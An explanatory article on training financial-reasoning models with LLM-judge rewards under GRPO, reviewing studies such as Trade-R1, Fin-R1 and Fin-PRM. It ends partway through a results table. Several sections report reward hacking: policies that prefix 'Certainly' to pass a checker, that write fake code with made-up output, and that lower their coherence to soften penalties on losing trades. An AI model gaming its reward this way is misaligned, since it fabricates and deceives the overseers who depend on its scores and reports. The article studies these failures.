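# Using an LLM judge as a reward signal for financial reasoning

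## How an LLM judge's score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and learns to produce more outputs like those that received higher rewards. For a mathematics problem, a short program can calculate the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Financial reasoning seldom ends in an answer that can be checked this way, so some developers have a second language model grade the first model's outputs.

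*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for picking stocks. In an example dated 13 August 2025, a language model receives a summary of the previous day's US market news and an instruction to invest as a turnaround specialist, someone who looks for distressed companies with new management and shrinking debts. The model writes out its reasoning, then names up to five stocks to buy or sell. The news that day held little for a turnaround specialist, and much of the model's reasoning is about companies with good quarterly results. One is G. Willi-Food, whose earnings per share had risen 570% in a year. The model writes that the news mentions no new management there, but then treats the jump in earnings as a hint that there might be some. During training, a second model grades outputs like this one. It receives the passages of news relevant to the chosen stocks, along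 with the reasoning and the picks, and scores how well these fit together from 0 to 1. A pick based on a management change that nobody reported should score low, regardless of what the share price did next.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the *judge* is the model that scores its outputs. The *reward* is the final number that the training algorithm uses to update the policy. It can be the judge's score alone or that score combined with something else, such as the return on the stocks in Trade-R1. Many judges score how closely the policy's answer matches a *reference answer*, which the developers take to be correct. An *independent measure* is an assessment of quality that played no part in training, such as a rule-based check, a different judge, a panel of experts or the realised outcome. Rewards usually rise during training because the algorithm is designed to raise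 them, so an independent measure is needed to establish that the financial reasoning also improved.

### Why finance turns to judges

Much financial work produces free text. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the software company Intuit to read a business's accounts and recommend one action that would raise its gross profit. Several recommendations may be sound for the same business, and each can be worded in many ways, so a program can't grade them by checking for a matching string.

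Exact matching can reject correct answers even when the answer is a single expression. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. On general science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Neither result comes from finance, where currencies, units and rounding probably give a string-matching program at least as many chances to go wrong.

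Instead of using reinforcement learning, developers could train a model to imitate people, but Ben Shoham and colleagues note that expert-written advice is expensive and hard to collect at scale. Businesses' past decisions are plentiful, but owners made them under constraints and with incomplete information, so a model that copied them would also copy the owners' mistakes.

The return on a trade can also serve as a check. Sun and colleagues object that a profit may come from luck, and that a policy trained on returns alone can memorise the winners of the training period and make up a justification afterwards. *FinRankGRPO* (2026) still uses a market signal. Its policy ranks assets from market news, and the reward is the rank correlation between that ranking and the order in which the assets went on to perform. In a backtest on 15 exchange-traded funds, this method had the highest mean annualised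 return and the highest Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of the methods compared. However, the reward does not depend on the quality of the policy's explanation, which is a serious omission when a client or regulator will read that explanation.

Developers turn the judge's opinion into a number in different ways. Trade-R1 averages several similarity scores. The Intuit judge uses a rubric of eleven yes-or-no criteria. Ten measure quality, and the score is the share of those that the advice meets. The eleventh sets the score to zero if the advice would seriously harm the business. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9, then averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it. This separates answers that would otherwise tie. The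 stock-prediction system in *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) uses three judges from different model families, whose scores on separate aspects of its behaviour feed back into its reward.

### From scores to advantages

Both the Trade-R1 and the Intuit policies learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy first writes several answers to the same prompt: eight in Trade-R1, twelve at Intuit, 64 in DeepSeekMath. The judge scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

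advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage applies to every token (word or word fragment) of the answer. The update makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. Some older methods train an additional network to estimate a prompt's expected reward, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

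Suppose the policy writes four explanations of the same stock pick, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.0225, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0625. They average 0.0225, so the standard deviation is 0.15.

| Explanation | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
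| D | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.67 |

The strongest push in the group is the one against D. B and C gain a little, because 0.8 happens to lie above this group's average. In a group with a mean of 0.85 the same score would count against them. (Some software computes the standard deviation with one fewer in the denominator, which shrinks all four advantages by the same factor and changes neither their signs nor their order.)

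If a more lenient judge adds 0.1 to every score, the scores become 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the mean becomes 0.85. Each score is as far from the mean as before and the standard deviation is still 0.15, so the advantages are still 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A uniformly lenient judge therefore does not harm training, but its scores will mislead anyone who reads them as absolute grades.

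The leniency cancels only if it is the same for every answer in the group and doesn't push any score past the top of the scale. If the judge adds 0.2 but cannot go above 1, the scores become 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, so A's score no longer differs from B's and C's. The cancellation also fails when the score multiplies another quantity that differs between answers, as in one of Trade-R1's two rewards.

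An error matters more when it changes the ranking. Suppose D is the explanation with the invented management change, and the judge misses the invention and scores it 0.9. The scores are now 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A and D get an advantage of 1, while B and C get −1. The one wrong score reinforces the fabrication and also makes the policy less likely to produce B and C, two decent explanations whose own scores didn't change.

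Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small difference in scores count as much as a large one. If seven answers in a group of eight tie and one scores slightly higher, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, regardless of the size of the gap, provided it is much larger than the tiny constant that most implementations add to prevent division by zero. A lead of 0.01 therefore produces the same advantages as one right answer among seven wrong ones, even if that lead is only noise in the judge's scores.

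When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the judge contributes nothing to the update. This happens often with right-or-wrong scoring. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from a small model. All eight answers received the same score in 65% to 67% of the groups, depending on the checker. Much of that may reflect questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. Graded scores such as 0.8 or 0.5 should make exact ties rarer, which is one reason to use a judge that returns them instead of marking answers right or wrong.

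### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A judge may score the same explanation 0.8 on one reading and 0.7 on the next. The error is random if it has nothing to do with what the question or the answer contains, once the answer's true quality is given. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, Gupta and Joshi set out the effect on training in a short calculation. Let *p* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *q* the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns *p* on average and a right one earns 1 − *q*. Subtracting the group mean removes the common part, and what remains to learn from is the gap between the two:

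*J* = 1 − *p* − *q*

One surveyed LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its *J*, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, is therefore about 0.5. If those errors were random, right answers would still earn a higher reward on average, but the gap would be about half what a perfect judge would give. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the exact factor. At a *J* of zero, the policy learns nothing about correctness from the judge, and below zero, training pushes it toward wrong answers.

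Experiments only partly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of its questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. A derivation in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that random error can also reverse the sign of an individual advantage when the answers in a group are close in quality.

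Systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer. For example, a judge might mark down correct figures in millions whenever the reference gives them in billions. The policy can easily adapt by writing billions. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built a comparable fault into a checker for arithmetic problems, so that it rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The policy first dropped the mark, then improved almost as much as it did with a faultless checker, but later. If the reference answers for one type of question are wrong, however, no change of style will help, and accuracy falls in proportion.

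A judge's error is exploitable if it systematically rewards bad answers and the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a judge might raise its score whenever an explanation cites a company filing, whether or not the filing exists. An answer with an invented citation then scores above its group's mean, so the update makes invented citations more likely. This repeats over later updates until nearly every answer has one. At that point the scores tie and no longer provide a training signal.

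Egashira and colleagues trained a policy with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the front of arithmetic that was otherwise mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with made-up output instead of doing the calculation, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a faultless checker. A third faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, much as a financial judge might well do on purpose. By about the fiftieth training step it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with clean rewards.

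These results all come from arithmetic tasks, with models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Other studies also cover a narrow range. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The mechanism follows from how GRPO computes advantages, so it should carry over to finance, but the rates at which it does damage may differ.

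### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

*Reward hacking*, or gaming, means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy can't exploit random error this way, because the error doesn't depend on any feature of the answer. The "Certainly" and "python" policies both gamed their checkers, although only the second lost the ability to do the task. *Over-optimisation* is a narrower term, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. In the standard early measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against small reward models that imitated a larger one. The larger model's score rose at first and then fell. They reasoned that well-behaved random noise in the small models would only have slowed the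 rise, so the fall needed another cause.

A common safeguard is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, and Intuit used 0.001.

Opinions differ on how much the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps. Ben Shoham and colleagues found it necessary because their policy drifted from the base model in early runs without it. Liu and colleagues left it out after seeing no gain in performance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping the training early: for a given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy can follow a faulty judge but does not correct the fault, though they warn that the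 result may be sensitive to the training settings. Xin points out that the penalty still applies when every answer in a group gets the same score. The advantages are then zero, so the penalty only pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

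## Choosing what the judge compares and what a rule should check

Developers first have to decide which differences between answers the judge should pick up. Suppose a company's operating margin rises from 12.4% to 13.1%, and the policy has to say by how much. The reference answer is "70 basis points" (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The policy might give any of these answers:

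| Answer | What it could mean | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percentage points | 13.1 − 12.4 | Right |
| 7 basis points | 0.07 percentage points | Wrong by a factor of ten |
| 0.7% | 0.7 percentage points, or 0.7% of 12.4 (about 9 basis points) | Ambiguous |
| 5.6% | 0.7 / 12.4, the relative change | Right only if the question asked for the relative change |

### Comparing the answer with a reference

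In the most direct design, the judge decides whether the policy's answer means the same as the reference. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo et al., 2025) used this design for a financial model with 7 billion parameters. The judge returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Under the judge's prompt, a numerical answer matches if it has the same value as the reference in a different format, such as 98% for 0.98, or if it agrees with the reference after rounding, such as 1.98 for 2.

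Under the format rule, a judge should accept "0.7 percentage points" and reject "7 basis points" and "5.6%". It should also accept "0.7%", because 0.7% and 70 basis points are both 0.007 as decimals. If the policy's 0.7% was a relative rise, the judge has rewarded a mistake. The rounding rule is looser than its example suggests, because read literally it lets 1.6 match a reference of 2, an error of 20%.

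*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter prompt for school mathematics and university exam questions. The prompt gives the judge the question, the last step of the solution and the reference answer, and tells it to reject anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so "0.7%" should fail.

Other developers ask the judge for a graded score. *UniDoc* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long illustrated documents of many kinds. The model first picks the relevant pages, and a rule scores its choice. It then writes an answer in its own words, and a judge scores that answer against the reference from 0 to 1. Advantages are calculated in separate groups for the two tasks, so a page selection is never compared with a written answer. Partial credit makes sense for an explanation that gives two of three causes, but less so for a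 wrong figure such as "7 basis points", which would mislead anyone who used it even though it has the right topic and unit.

These judges assess the final answer and largely ignore how the policy reached it. A policy that subtracts the wrong years' margins but happens to get the correct answer of 70 basis points earns the full reward.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried five versions on 100 examples from FinQA, a benchmark of numerical questions about financial data, and ran each version five times. With the best version, Qwen2.5-72B disagreed with human labels in 0.4% of its judgements, and GPT-4o in 2.8%. Adding the original question to that prompt raised the rates to 8.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and 6.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that longer inputs confuse the judge. But whether "5.6%" is right depends on the question. The reference could include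 the missing information, as in "70 basis points, as an absolute change in the operating margin", though the researchers did not test this.

### Measuring similarity with text embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

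The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The calculation takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a vector's direction mostly reflects topic and wording. "The margin rose by 70 basis points" and "The margin fell by 70 basis points" differ in one word, so their similarity is likely to be close to 1 although their meanings are opposite.

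Su and colleagues suggest embeddings as a possible reward but did not test them. They tested a cruder measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. In the margin example, "7 basis points" shares two of four distinct words with the reference and scores 0.5. "0.7 percentage points" shares one of five and scores 0.2, while "0.7%" and "5.6%" score 0. These four scores have a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of about 0.205, so GRPO would give "7 basis points" an advantage of 1.59 and the correct answer, "0.7 percentage points", only 0.12. An embedding model would probably treat basis points and percentage points as related, which should help the correct answer, but it may still barely distinguish 7 from 70.

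In Su and colleagues' experiments, word overlap was a poor reward even without such traps. A model trained on it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 41.7% on school mathematics, below the untrained model's 43.4%. Training with a right-or-wrong rule instead raised the score to 57.2%. The researchers think word overlap gave correct answers lower scores when they contained extra words.

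### Comparing the reasoning with the evidence

Trade-R1's judge scores three links between evidence, reasoning and decision, without using a reference answer. It can catch an invented management change, which a comparison of final answers would miss.

Checking that the evidence, reasoning and conclusion fit together doesn't show whether the policy had the right evidence. Suppose the question is about a whole company's margin, but the policy quotes a passage giving the retail division's margins of 12.4% and 13.1%. If it quotes the passage accurately, subtracts correctly and reports a rise of 70 basis points, its answer is consistent with its evidence but still wrong. Xu and colleagues note a related limit in their own system, where the model sees only the pages it picked earlier when it writes its answer, so it can't recover one it left out.

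### Scoring against a rubric

Rubrics like Intuit's can also filter training data. Liu, Guo and colleagues used a judge to select worked examples, keeping only those that met all seven yes-or-no criteria. The reasoning had to be internally consistent, share terms with the standard answer, contain at least three steps, agree logically with the standard answer, avoid repetition, suit the financial task and follow the instructions.

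Requiring all seven criteria can keep a wrong answer from earning most of the reward. One version of Fin-R1, trained only to imitate worked examples, had to calculate a price–earnings ratio. It correctly found earnings of 4 yuan per share and divided the share price of 40 yuan by 4 to get 10, but then concluded that the ratio was 100. A careful judge would fail this output on consistency, and perhaps also on agreement with the standard answer. If the score were the share of criteria met, the output would still get 6/7 or 5/7, about 0.86 or 0.71. A program that checked the last number against the standard answer would give it zero.

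Criteria can also penalise good work. For instance, a sound explanation in unusual words may fail the test for shared terms. A fault that no criterion covers does not reduce the policy's reward.

### What a rule should check

A short program could catch most of the errors in the margin example more reliably than a judge, provided that the policy ends each answer in a fixed form, such as a value, a unit, a direction and a period. The program would convert every value to basis points, so that 0.7 percentage points becomes 70 and 7 basis points stays 7. It could reject a bare percentage for a change in a margin, because the policy can always write "percentage points" or "relative change" instead.

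Sign and period need their own fields, because an answer of 70 basis points can still report a fall instead of a rise, or compare two quarters when the question asks about two years. The program can also redo the arithmetic from the figures the policy quotes. This would catch the price–earnings ratio of 100, and any correct total that doesn't follow from those figures.

The tolerance should follow from the precision of the data. Rounding can shift each published margin by up to 0.05 percentage points, so a reported rise from 12.4% to 13.1% means a true rise of between 60 and 80 basis points. A policy that works from unrounded accounts and answers 68 deserves full credit, which it gets with a tolerance of 10 basis points around the published rise of 70. A tolerance of one percentage point would also accept an answer of 7 basis points, or even a fall of 20. The policy that Egashira and colleagues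 trained with a near-match checker soon exploited that kind of leniency.

Rules can also have loopholes. In UniDoc, a page selection earns 1 if it is exactly right, 0.5 if it includes all the right pages and some others, and 0 if a right page is missing. A policy that named every page would always earn at least 0.5. The trained model did not learn to do this. On one benchmark of long documents, its 7-billion-parameter version picked exactly the right pages 44% of the time. Still, a rule has an advantage over a judge here, because developers can see this loophole in the formula, while they usually have to find a judge's loopholes by experiment.

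A rule also works only on answers it can parse. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of their mathematics problems and 45.4% of their questions across many subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. When a program can't read an answer such as "roughly seven-tenths of a point", passing it to the judge would be better than marking it wrong. The judge is also the natural choice for checking whether the policy has attributed the rise in the margin to causes that the company's report supports.

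### How three financial systems divide the work

In *FinLMM-R1*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) largely avoided the problem by writing questions that a rule can check. They generated 89,378 multiple-choice questions, many about charts and tables, from 23,397 reports on Chinese listed companies. In the first of two training stages, the policy answers text-only questions from a general dataset and earns rewards for matching the reference exactly and for formatting its output correctly.

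The second stage adds images and three rewards. One rewards choosing the relevant image from a set with distractors, and another rewards keeping the reasoning within a target length range. The third comes from BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to predict from the policy's reasoning whether the final answer is correct. They keep retraining BERT on the policy's latest outputs.

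On their financial test, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% without the BERT reward, to 53.4% without the length reward, and to 53.3% without the image reward. With 3,823 questions, the differences of about half a point between these results are too small to rank the three rewards. BERT scores the reasoning without comparing it with anything, so it isn't a judge in the sense used here. It sees neither the chart nor the reference, so if the policy misreads a bar and then reasons fluently from the wrong number, BERT may well give it a high score.

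In Fin-R1's reinforcement learning stage, a rule checks only the layout of a response. Fin-R1 uses a language model, Qwen2.5-Max, to check whether the answer matches the reference, even though every question has a definite answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues nonetheless call both rewards rule-based.

The researchers compared possible judges with people, but for tasks other than supplying the reward. Besides the FinQA test, they had Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and human annotators score 20 pieces of reasoning on the seven criteria. Qwen2.5-72B's scores were closer to the humans', so they chose it to filter the worked examples. With only 20 items, even perfect agreement would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate of up to about 14%. Neither comparison included Qwen2.5-Max, the model that supplied the reward.

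Fin-R1 also shows that a reward for the final answer can leave the reasoning unchecked. With reinforcement learning alone, the average score on five financial benchmarks rose only from 65.6 to 67.8, and some outputs became incoherent, including one with the words "apple banana" in the middle of a price–earnings calculation. The reward covered only the layout and the final answer, so it did nothing to discourage this. Training the model to imitate the filtered examples before reinforcement learning brought the average to 71.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.2. A language model also graded these benchmark answers, so the gains depend partly on how models judge answers.

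Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fin-PRM* against relying on a judge alone. They say its scores are opaque, hard to reproduce and not grounded firmly enough in financial knowledge, whereas many steps in financial reasoning, such as calculations and factual lookups, can be verified. They built a process reward model that scores the individual steps of a solution as well as the whole.

A judge rates the quality of each step from 0 to 1. A second model continues from that step eight times, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer becomes another score. Two further checks are whether the step leads towards the known answer and whether its claims agree with definitions taken from expert analyses. For the whole solution, a rule compares the chosen option with the answer key. The researchers labelled 3,000 worked solutions this way and trained a smaller model to predict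 the labels. This model supplies the scores during reinforcement learning.

The design depends on the judge more than the argument for the design implies. Qwen3-235B extracted the definitions, rates the quality of each step and carries out both checks. If it misunderstands a concept, the same error can affect all of these signals. Only the continuations and the answer key add information from outside that model.

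The way the scores combine also matters. A whole solution gets a positive label if

outcome + 1.5 × coverage > 1.25

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and coverage is the share of the required financial concepts that the solution mentions. A wrong answer that mentions every concept scores 1.5 and passes. A correct answer that mentions none scores 1.0 and fails. Wrong answers may seldom cover so much, but a policy could learn to list the relevant terms.

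A similar problem can arise in the final reward, which gives equal weight to the outcome and to the sum of two predicted scores, one for the steps and one for the whole solution. If each prediction runs from 0 to 1, a correct solution with two scores of 0.2 earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, while a wrong one with two scores of 0.9 earns 0.9. Multiplying by the outcome instead of adding it would prevent this, but when every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the better attempts.

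Despite these weaknesses, the method worked well in the reported tests. The policy reached 70.5% on CFLUE, a Chinese financial benchmark, and 62.8% on FinQA, a gain of 3.3 percentage points over rewarding the final answer alone. The reward model also helped choose training examples. A model trained on the 1,000 solutions it ranked highest scored 58.2% on CFLUE, compared with 43.8% for a model trained on a random selection. Selecting with a much larger reward model built for mathematics gave 57.1%, so most of the benefit did not depend on specialising in finance.

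### How much a judge gains over a rule

Su and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of a rule and a judge, although not in finance. Their exam questions span 48 subjects, including economics, law and management. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with rewards from either a rule or a judge of similar size that had been trained to copy the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B. All results below use RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, with right-or-wrong rewards.

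| Questions | Training examples | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 30,000 | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| School mathematics | 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| University exams | 30,000 | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| University exams | 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |
| NaturalReasoning (general reasoning) | 30,000 | 29.4% | 39.8% |
| WebInstruct (questions from the web) | 30,000 | 33.9% | 44.0% |

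Training with the judge gives modestly better results than training with the rule on 30,000 examples of mathematics or exam questions. The gap becomes large with 100,000, mainly because the policy trained with the rule gets worse. Using the judge's probability as the reward instead of its verdict sometimes helped further. With REINFORCE, this raised accuracy on the exam questions from 27.3% to 31.2%, but with REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, both gave about 29%.

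Two features of the experiment probably make the judge look better than it is. First, the smaller judge was trained using Qwen2.5-72B, which also graded the final tests, so a policy could score higher by adapting to that model's grading biases. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.86), but the two models may share some errors. Second, the rule was weak. It only checked whether the policy's answer contained the reference text. The mathematics references average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, so almost any correct answer in different words would fail. The comparison shows that a judge beats string matching on long, free-form references, but not whether it would beat a program that converts units and applies a sensible tolerance to a margin or a growth rate.

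The 3.3-point gain that Zhu and colleagues report may be the better guide for finance. CFLUE's questions are multiple choice, so a rule can check the answers against a key without a judge, and the baseline was a rule well suited to the task. Zhu and colleagues kept that rule in their reward and added the judge-derived scores to it.

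## Combining similarity scores with market returns: the Trade-R1 experiment

Zhu and colleagues could combine a judge's scores with an answer key because their questions had right answers. A stock pick has only a return, which a program can compute exactly but may come from luck. Sun and colleagues, from the Chinese companies StepFun and FinStep and two universities in Shanghai, still trained Trade-R1 on returns, but used a judge's score to adjust the reward.

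### What the market and the judge measure

Sun and colleagues trained the policy, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, on daily briefings about A-shares, the stocks of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, from July 2024 to June 2025. They paired each briefing with 15 investment styles, such as the turnaround specialist or a "dividend detective" who looks for sustainable high yields. About 240 trading days in the year give roughly 3,600 prompts, but the 15 prompts for each day share the same news and the same subsequent market movements.

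The market reward *r* is the excess return of the chosen stocks over the next ten days:

*r* = sum of [weight × (stock's return − index's return)] − 0.3%

The index is the CSI 300, which tracks 300 large Chinese companies, and the 0.3% covers trading costs. Each stock is weighted by the company's market value. In the August 2025 example, the model bought Webtoon, G. Willi-Food, Antalpha, Caribou Biosciences and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is by far the largest of the five, so under this weighting it would have determined most of the return, although the judge would have scored the reasoning about all five.

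The judge is Doubao-seed-1.8. The policy's input averages nearly 30,000 tokens, and Sun and colleagues expected a judge to overlook details in a text that long. A program therefore finds the passages in the briefing that name a chosen stock, and an embedding model keeps those most similar to the policy's output. This cuts the judge's input to about 10,000 tokens and halves the evaluation time per training step.

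The selection could also remove relevant evidence before the judge sees it. For example, it would drop a passage about price controls on medicines if the passage named none of the chosen stocks. The embedding model also favours passages that resemble the policy's own text, so if the policy writes about a company's sales and ignores its debts, the judge is more likely to see the passage on sales than one on debts.

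From this shortened evidence, the judge produces three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Factuality:** whether the evidence supports the reasoning.
- **Deduction:** whether the decision follows from the reasoning.
- **Consistency:** whether the decision fits the evidence.

The similarity score *s* is their average. If *s* is 0.9, no component can be below 0.7, but if *s* is 0.67, one component could be zero. An answer with entirely invented facts could still reach 0.67 if its decision followed closely from those facts and happened to fit the real evidence.

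None of the three scores directly measures whether the picks suit the investment style. In the August example, the instruction called for distressed companies, but a judge could still rate the case for companies with good results as factual and consistent.

### Three reward formulas

Sun and colleagues proposed two ways to combine *r* and *s*. One adds them:

reward = *r* + 2*s*

The other multiplies the return by a factor that depends on *s*, with different factors for gains and losses:

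reward = *r* × (0.5 + *s*) if *r* is positive
reward = *r* × (2 − *s*) if *r* is zero or negative

Trade-R1 calls these the fixed-effect and dynamic-effect rewards, but the names "additive" and "asymmetric" are easier to keep apart. For comparison, Trade-R1 also includes a policy trained on the plain product, *r* × *s*.

| Excess return | *s* | Plain product | Asymmetric | Additive, *r* as a decimal | Additive, *r* in percentage points |
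|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| +2% | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 1.82 | 3.8 |
| −4% | 0.9 | −0.036 | −0.044 | 1.76 | −2.2 |
| −4% | 0.1 | −0.004 | −0.076 | 0.16 | −3.8 |

Under the asymmetric rule, a badly argued 4% gain can earn the same reward as a well-argued 2% gain. The factor applied to gains runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so an answer with no coherence can still receive a higher reward than a perfectly coherent one if its return is more than three times as large. The score therefore never removes the reward for a gain completely, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a "validity filter".

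The additive rule depends heavily on the unit of *r*. If *r* is a decimal, a well-argued 4% loss gets a reward of 1.76 and a badly argued 4% gain only 0.44, so the judge's score determines almost all of the reward. If *r* is in percentage points, the gain gets a much higher reward than the loss. Sun and colleagues do not state the unit, but they chose the coefficient of 2 "to balance magnitudes", which makes percentage points more plausible. The two multiplicative rules avoid this problem because changing the unit multiplies all the rewards in a group by the same constant, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

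Under the additive rule, the judge influences the update less on volatile days. Sun and colleagues argue that the rule gives a constant incentive to reason well, whatever the market does, but this holds for the reward and not the advantage. A lead of 0.3 in similarity adds 0.6 percentage points to the reward, which is a large part of a standard deviation if returns within the group vary by about one point, but only about an eighth if they vary by five.

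*Janus-Q* (2026), which also trains a language model to trade, objects more broadly that competing objectives may offset one another in an additive reward. In this case, a high enough return can make up for any amount of incoherence. *Janus-Q* proposes a hierarchical gate instead.

### Incoherence as a way to soften losses

A more serious flaw of simply multiplying the return by the similarity score is that when a trade loses money, a worse explanation gets a higher reward. For a 4% loss, the reward is −0.036 when the similarity is 0.9 but −0.004 when it is 0.1.

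Under GRPO, this directly trains the model to be less coherent. The four explanations from the first section had similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. If they all recommend the same stock and it gains 4%, the plain product gives them the usual advantages of 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. If it loses 4%, the advantages become −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67, so the update most strongly reinforces the least coherent explanation. Under the asymmetric rule, the four explanations receive rewards of −0.044, −0.048, −0.048 and −0.060 for the same loss, which restores the original advantages.

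Sun and colleagues found this predicted pattern. The policy trained on the plain product had an average similarity of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, where it also hallucinated more often. With the asymmetric rule, similarity on losing trades was 0.966. They conclude that the first policy had learned to lower its similarity score to reduce the penalty for losing trades.

The gap between gains and losses doesn't quite prove this, because the policy writes its explanation before anyone knows the return, so it would have to anticipate which trades were likely to lose. Days with thin evidence could also produce both weaker explanations and worse picks, creating a gap even if the policy had learned no such trick. The same comparison for the untrained model would help separate these two possibilities, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

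The overall level of similarity is stronger evidence against the plain product. Both of its scores are far below the untrained model's average of 0.897 on Chinese stocks, the market these figures appear to describe. That makes sense if the policy can't predict gains and losses. Training rewards coherence on days when the group's picks rise and punishes it on days when they fall. These effects largely cancel, so training doesn't reliably protect the quality of the reasoning.

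The asymmetric rule may have its own side effect of favoring risky portfolios over safe ones with the same average return. For a perfectly coherent answer, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and losses by 1. The factors are equal at *s* = 0.75, and above that gains count for more. Suppose four of eight coherent answers choose a safe portfolio with zero excess return and the other four choose risky ones, two of which gain 4% and two of which lose 4%. Both approaches return zero on average, but the risky answers get a mean advantage of 0.14 and the safe ones −0.14. The bias disappears if the risky answers all gain or all lose together, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. How often the bias affects training therefore depends on how much the answers' picks differ.

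### Results in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues tested the policies on the Chinese and US markets from July to October 2025. All training used Chinese data, so the US test shows whether what the policies learned carried over to another market. For each day, they combined the picks from all the investment styles into one portfolio, giving more weight to larger companies and to stocks that more styles had chosen. They replaced a tenth of the holdings every day.

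The tables give means and standard deviations, with five training runs for each trained policy. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak.

**Chinese A-shares**

| Measure | CSI 300 index | Untrained | Returns only | Additive | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | 17.91% | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 37.76% ± 1.65 |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.313 | 2.791 ± 0.192 | 3.028 ± 0.067 | 3.065 ± 0.066 | 3.036 ± 0.081 |
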